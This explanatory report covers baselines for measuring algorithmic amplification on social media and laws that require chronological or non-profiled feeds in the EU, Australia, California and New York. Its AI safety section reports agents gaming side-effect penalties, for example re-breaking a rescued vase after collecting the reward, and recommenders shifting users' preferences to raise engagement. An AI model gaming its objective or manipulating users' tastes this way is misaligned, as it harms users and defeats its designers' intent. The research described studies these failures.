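But a rule can be easy to understand without being neutral. The bill also exempted sorting by number of views, which gives the most attention to posts that already have the most. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani add that the rule alone does not explain the outcome, which also depends on what large numbers of people post and how they adapt to the rule. They note that a purely chronological feed has no defence against spam and can contain more posts that come close to breaking a platform's rules.

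Narayanan goes further and says there is "no neutral way to design social media". In his view, chronological feeds also favour people who already have a large audience, repeat users' demographic biases and make it unpredictable which posts spread. He argues in AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* that recommendation algorithms inevitably amplify some speech and suppress others. He would prefer better ranking, which could counteract harmful patterns.

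Lum and Lazovich conclude that measuring amplification directly is "difficult if not impossible" without a baseline unaffected by the platform's past. They suggest that a platform instead count how many people see harmful content. To assess fairness, it would compare how much exposure different groups get and check separately that readers are still satisfied.

Counting how many people see a post makes sense for threats or incitement to violence. If 1,000 people see a threat, it hardly matters whether a chronological feed would have shown it to 900 or 1,100. But a platform choosing a default still needs to compare feeds to know which would show the threat to fewer people.

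Measures of inequality also depend on a choice of baseline, because they treat an equal split as the ideal. Bower and colleagues, including Lum and Lazovich, measured the share of views that went to the top 1% of accounts. They acknowledge that calling concentrated attention unfair is a "normative assumption." For the user who follows two news outlets and eight friends, equal exposure for every account would make the feed 20% news. Some users would welcome that, but others follow the outlets because they want more news.

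In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) keep the concept of amplification but state the comparison more carefully. They define "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in what people see under one algorithm compared with another, while user behaviour stays the same. A study should specify the content counted, the baseline and the period covered. They accept that no baseline is universally correct, though some make better comparisons than others, and recommend testing more than two algorithms.

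A few studies already report more than one baseline. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts with set interests and compared the share of videos matching those interests with a range between two baselines. These were the share each account saw early on, before any clear amplification, and a fixed rate used for every run.

Holding user behaviour constant raises a similar difficulty, because researchers have to decide how a typical user behaves. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, describe findings that seem to conflict. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, while records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as through other websites. An audit that uses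 such automated accounts may accurately show what the system offers but reveal little about what people watch.

The approach of Stray, Thorburn and Bengani seems the most useful for choosing a default, because a platform can compare the feeds it might adopt without first deciding which is neutral. In the news example, the platform would report that news makes up 83% of one feed, 50% of another and 20% of a third. Whether the ranked feed amplifies news is then a question about wording, and the platform can consider which of the three feeds serves people best.

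### The same problem in AI safety theory

Researchers in AI safety ran into the problem of baselines when they tried to stop AI systems from causing unintended damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a DeepMind paper, consider an agent that earns a reward for a task and pays a penalty for changing its surroundings in other ways. At each step it receives

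reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The number β sets how much side effects matter. The hard part is choosing the baseline, and the researchers used small simulated worlds to show how the obvious choices fail.

One possible baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. When the customer eats the sushi, the world changes irreversibly, and the agent receives a penalty even though it did not cause the change. With two of the three distance measures the researchers tried, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt.

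Another possible baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This solves the sushi problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

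Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to reset the baseline at every step to what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. In their tests this removed both faults, but it needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the broken vase is already part of the baseline by then. The researchers correct for this by projecting the states with and without the action into the future and comparing the results.

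A chronological baseline has much the same weakness. Switching ranking off today shows what happens without it from now on, but the chronological feed still includes accounts that ranking encouraged people to follow last year. The AI researchers can simulate both futures from the moment of each action, whereas a social media researcher would need a group of people who had never used the ranked feed.

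Krakovna and colleagues also warn that doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means crashing. Spilling coffee in the car looks harmless compared with a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but the researchers say this is hard to define in a way that works for every task. An unfiltered feed full of spam would be a similarly poor baseline, since almost any ranking would look good beside it.

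*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of a baseline to users' tastes and explicitly links this to research on side effects. The researchers worry that a system trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to change what people like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Ordinary measures of engagement would count such a change as success.

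To detect such changes, they need to know how a person's tastes would have developed otherwise. They call the person's initial preferences a "very crude" baseline, since people change their minds for ordinary reasons. Ideally, they would compare the person with someone who could see all the available content and decide freely what to take in. Nobody can observe such a person, so they use a random feed as an approximation and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

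They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. One recommender tried to maximize immediate engagement and another long-run engagement. A third gave equal weight to how much its choices would please users as they were now, as they had been at the start, and as they would have become with a random feed. Higher scores are better:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
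|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, all three counted | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximized long-run engagement scored best when judged by users' current preferences because it had shifted those preferences in a direction that made users more predictable. Judged by either baseline, its choices were worse than useless. The third system avoided most of this. The researchers describe its loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would agree, since 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49.

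The two baselines also differ from each other. With the random feed, the simulated users' tastes drifted from their initial preferences in the opposite direction from where the engagement-maximizing systems pushed them. Someone who took the initial preferences as neutral would therefore say that the random feed had changed people too.

The experiment shows that the method can work, but not that real platforms change people's tastes this way. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. Their simulated users also adjust their tastes to the content they expect to see, so a random feed drawn from a different pool would probably have produced a different "natural" shift. On a real platform, a random draw of posts would mostly show users what the most active accounts write, and the method would treat the resulting tastes as natural.

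Carroll and colleagues treat both baselines as regions where a recommender is unlikely to do much harm, and combine them because neither is reliable alone. They do not claim that natural shifts are always good. The method is cautious by design, so it will sometimes penalize a harmless change, such as a user developing a real interest in something new. A system that aimed only to match people's initial preferences would try to prevent any change in them, which the researchers say they do not want.

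## Laws that require a chronological or non-profiled feed

Several governments require platforms to let users avoid engagement-ranked feeds. Some require only an option, which leaves the ranked feed in place and lets users look for the alternative. Others require a prompt that asks users to choose, or a default that gives them the alternative unless someone changes the setting.

The European Union requires platforms to offer a non-profiled feed as an option, and Australia is preparing to require a prompt about that choice. California and New York have passed laws that make a non-profiled feed the default for minors, which can be changed only with a parent's consent. The experiments are a better guide to the effects of an option than of a default, because when few people choose an option, most of the platform stays the same, as it did in the experiments.

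### The European option

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option not based on profiling. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests or behaviour. The rule has applied to the first group of platforms since August 2023.

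The alternative doesn't have to be chronological, and the platform can keep the profiled feed as its default. Article 27 also requires platforms to let users change their choice at any time, from the part of the app where the ranked posts appear. But EU law does not require platforms to ask users which feed they want (The Next Web, *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds*).

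Neither article specifies how long a choice must last. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. The court considered the resets a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that interferes with free choice. It gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that, up to €5 million. The ruling was preliminary, and Meta said it would appeal.

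When Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users with chronological feeds to the ranked feed, those users engaged more and their opinions shifted to the right. An app that resets to its ranked feed does something similar to people who have opted out. However, they can switch back at every visit, whereas the researchers paid participants to stay on one feed. The rise in engagement also suggests that a company has a commercial reason to let the choice lapse.

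### The Australian prompt

Australia's Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on November 25, 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Most of the bill concerns a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The part about feeds is a plan called "My Feed, My Way", which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Communications Minister Anika Wells had announced in September.

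Albanese and Wells explained in *My feed, My Way* that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users could opt in to personalised recommendations, or opt out and see "the friends and creators they choose to follow". The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from social media. Wells said platforms would have to respect the choice when people open the app, an issue Bits of Freedom had to take to court.

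The exact requirement does not exist yet. The law firm Mallesons noted in *Digital duty of care* that the September draft of the bill did not directly address feed choice. The government apparently intended to use the minister's power to require "user empowerment tools". The version that passed makes such tools mandatory, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

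The Australian government is still consulting on rules about which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). Wells announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care. The maximum penalty for breaching that duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

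The Australian Greens' *Greens urge Government to move quickly and pass serious algorithm regulation* (2026) called instead for a default, a "strong Opt-in system" under which people would get an algorithmic feed only if they asked for one. Wells ruled this out in favour of a pop-up box that asks users to choose, Rintoul reports in *Social media laws*.

A prompt can be almost as weak as an option or almost as strong as a default, depending on what happens to people who close it without answering. If they keep the recommended feed, most of those who don't care will stay with it. If they can't continue without choosing, there is no default, and the wording and order of the two buttons may matter a good deal. Repeated prompts could also wear people down. If someone who has already chosen the followed accounts is asked again every month, one mistaken tap could switch them back. The rules could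 prevent this by having platforms repeat the question only to people who still have the recommended feed.

### Defaults for minors in California and New York

California's SB 976, which became law in September 2024, prohibits platforms from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent. The term covers feeds that select or order users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. Exceptions include search results and posts by accounts the user has asked to see, as long as the platform doesn't use other information about the user to order them.

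Until the end of 2026, the law's ban applies only if a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 1, 2027, the statute requires a platform to have reasonably determined that a user is not a minor before showing them an addictive feed without parental consent. This rule is much stronger, because a platform that has not checked someone's age would have to treat that person as a minor.

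In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the region refused to block the feed rules as a whole and said it was too early to judge the age-checking rules. Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own challenges.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, defines addictive feeds similarly and also requires parental consent before a platform can show them to users under 18. It adds a ban on making the service worse or more expensive for minors because the platform cannot show them such a feed. The Act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules she proposed in September 2025.

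Neither California nor New York requires chronological order or lets the minor decide. A 17-year-old in Sydney could choose a feed without asking anyone, while a 17-year-old in Los Angeles or New York would need a parent's permission for the ranked one. The strength of the default will therefore depend on how many parents agree, and a teenager who wants the ranked feed may ask more than once.

### Which feeds would comply

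The Australian plan gives users a choice of feed rather than changing the default, and the announcement doesn't mention chronological order. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) nevertheless describes the plan as a move to chronological defaults. GeekRadar points out that choosing a feed of followed accounts determines whose posts appear, but not their order.

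The laws therefore accept different feeds:

| Feed | EU, Article 38 | Australia, as announced | California and New York, minors without parental consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Followed accounts, by predicted engagement | Not allowed | Not ruled out | Not allowed |
| The platform's most-liked posts, the same for everyone | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

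For the EU and Australia, the table refers to the alternative that a platform must offer alongside its usual feed.

The middle row matters most for Australia. If the rules don't specify the order of posts, a platform could comply by removing strangers' posts and still ranking the rest for engagement. On Facebook in 2020, when the feed drew mainly on friends and followed pages, this would have changed little. On X in 2023, it would have removed about half the feed. None of the main experiments assigned people to such a feed, so they cannot show how much of a chronological feed's effect it would preserve.

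The bottom row shows a possible loophole in the other laws, since a list of the most-liked posts could still favour hostile ones. Brady and colleagues thought that platform-wide popularity did more than personalization to amplify toxic political posts on Bluesky.

### How many people would switch

More Americans prefer chronological feeds (46%) than algorithmic ones (26%), according to a September 2026 poll in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. The other 28% chose neither. Among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones.

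People who say they prefer a chronological feed often don't use one. In the X experiment, only 24% of participants were using it at the start, although anyone could switch. This figure is not directly comparable with the poll, because regular X users may like ranking more than other Americans do. But some of the gap is probably due to habit or not knowing that the setting exists, and a prompt removes both obstacles. A reasonable guess is that a persistent option would attract up to a quarter of users and a well-designed prompt between a quarter and a half. The poll is less helpful for predicting the effect of a default, because the 28% without a preference would mostly keep whatever feed they were given.

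The heaviest users' preference for algorithms makes only a small difference to these estimates. Suppose a fifth of users spend three hours a day on a platform and the rest spend half an hour. If 46% of all users choose the chronological feed, made up of 38% of the heavy users and 48% of the others, the people who switch would account for about 42% of all time on the platform. The preference is a bigger problem for a government that is mainly worried about compulsive use, because the people it most wants to reach are the least likely to switch.

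Meta's 2020 experiment allows a rough estimate of the effect on time. The chronological feed cut time spent by 11% on Instagram and 21% on Facebook. If those who switched under each law reacted as the volunteers did, and had started with average use, total time would fall as follows:

| Design | Assumed share on the chronological feed | Fall in time, Instagram | Fall in time, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
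| Persistent option | 24% | 3% | 5% |
| Prompt | 46% | 5% | 10% |
| Default | 80% | 9% | 17% |

The first share comes from X, the second comes from the poll, and the 80% is an assumption. The table may also misstate how people react, because people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently from volunteers whom Meta randomly assigned to one.

### Attitudes and content

Judging by the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, adults who have used a ranked feed for years will hardly change their political attitudes within a few months of switching to a chronological one. A prompt will therefore probably not reduce polarization before the next election.

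If ranking influences people mainly by leading them to follow certain accounts, as Gauthier and colleagues think, a law that reaches people when they join could prevent an effect that a later switch doesn't undo. Australia's plan, which covers both new and existing users, might therefore do more for new ones. But a feed of followed accounts is nearly empty on the day someone joins, so new users will probably go back to recommendations. A second prompt a few weeks later could be more useful than the one at sign-up.

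The effect on content would depend on what else the platform removes along with the ranking. In Meta's experiment, the chronological feed had more content from untrustworthy sources, but it also lacked Facebook's usual demotion of such sources. Article 38 does not require a platform to stop demoting these sources, because demoting a source equally for all users does not involve profiling them. A non-profiled feed that kept the demotions might avoid much of the increase.

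### Whole countries and minors

An optional chronological or non-profiled feed that a few percent of users choose resembles the experiments fairly closely, since most readers keep the ranked feed and people who post have little reason to change their behavior. Making such a feed the default for a whole country would also change the incentives of people who post, an effect that partial rollouts cannot test. The last row of the time-spent table is therefore the least reliable.

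The evidence for the California and New York laws is also limited because none of the main experiments tested a feed's effects on minors. The researchers focused on politics, while the two states are more concerned with compulsive use, sleep and mental health. The most relevant result is that adults spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when given a chronological feed, which makes some reduction among teenagers likely. It doesn't show how large that reduction would be, or whether teenagers would sleep more or move to games and group chats.

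The effect could be larger on teenagers than on adults if teenagers mostly use video apps, where little of what they watch comes from accounts they follow. A non-profiled feed on such an app would have to draw on a wide pool of videos. On TipTop, a random feed showed more toxic posts to the users who had previously seen the smallest share of them. A teenager who avoids upsetting videos could likewise see more of them without personalization, unless the platform filters them out for all minors. California's and New York's restrictions on profiling allow such a filter.

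Australia could collect better evidence during its transition. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) gave the online safety regulator power to make platforms report on how well their compliance measures work. These reports could include how many people chose each feed and how many were still using it six months later. If the rules also made platforms introduce the prompt to different users on randomly chosen dates, researchers could compare people who had received it with people still waiting. This would measure the effect of the law's actual prompt on ordinary users, including 16- and 17-year-olds. It would show little about whether people post differently, partly because many of the accounts Australians follow are aimed mainly at audiences abroad.
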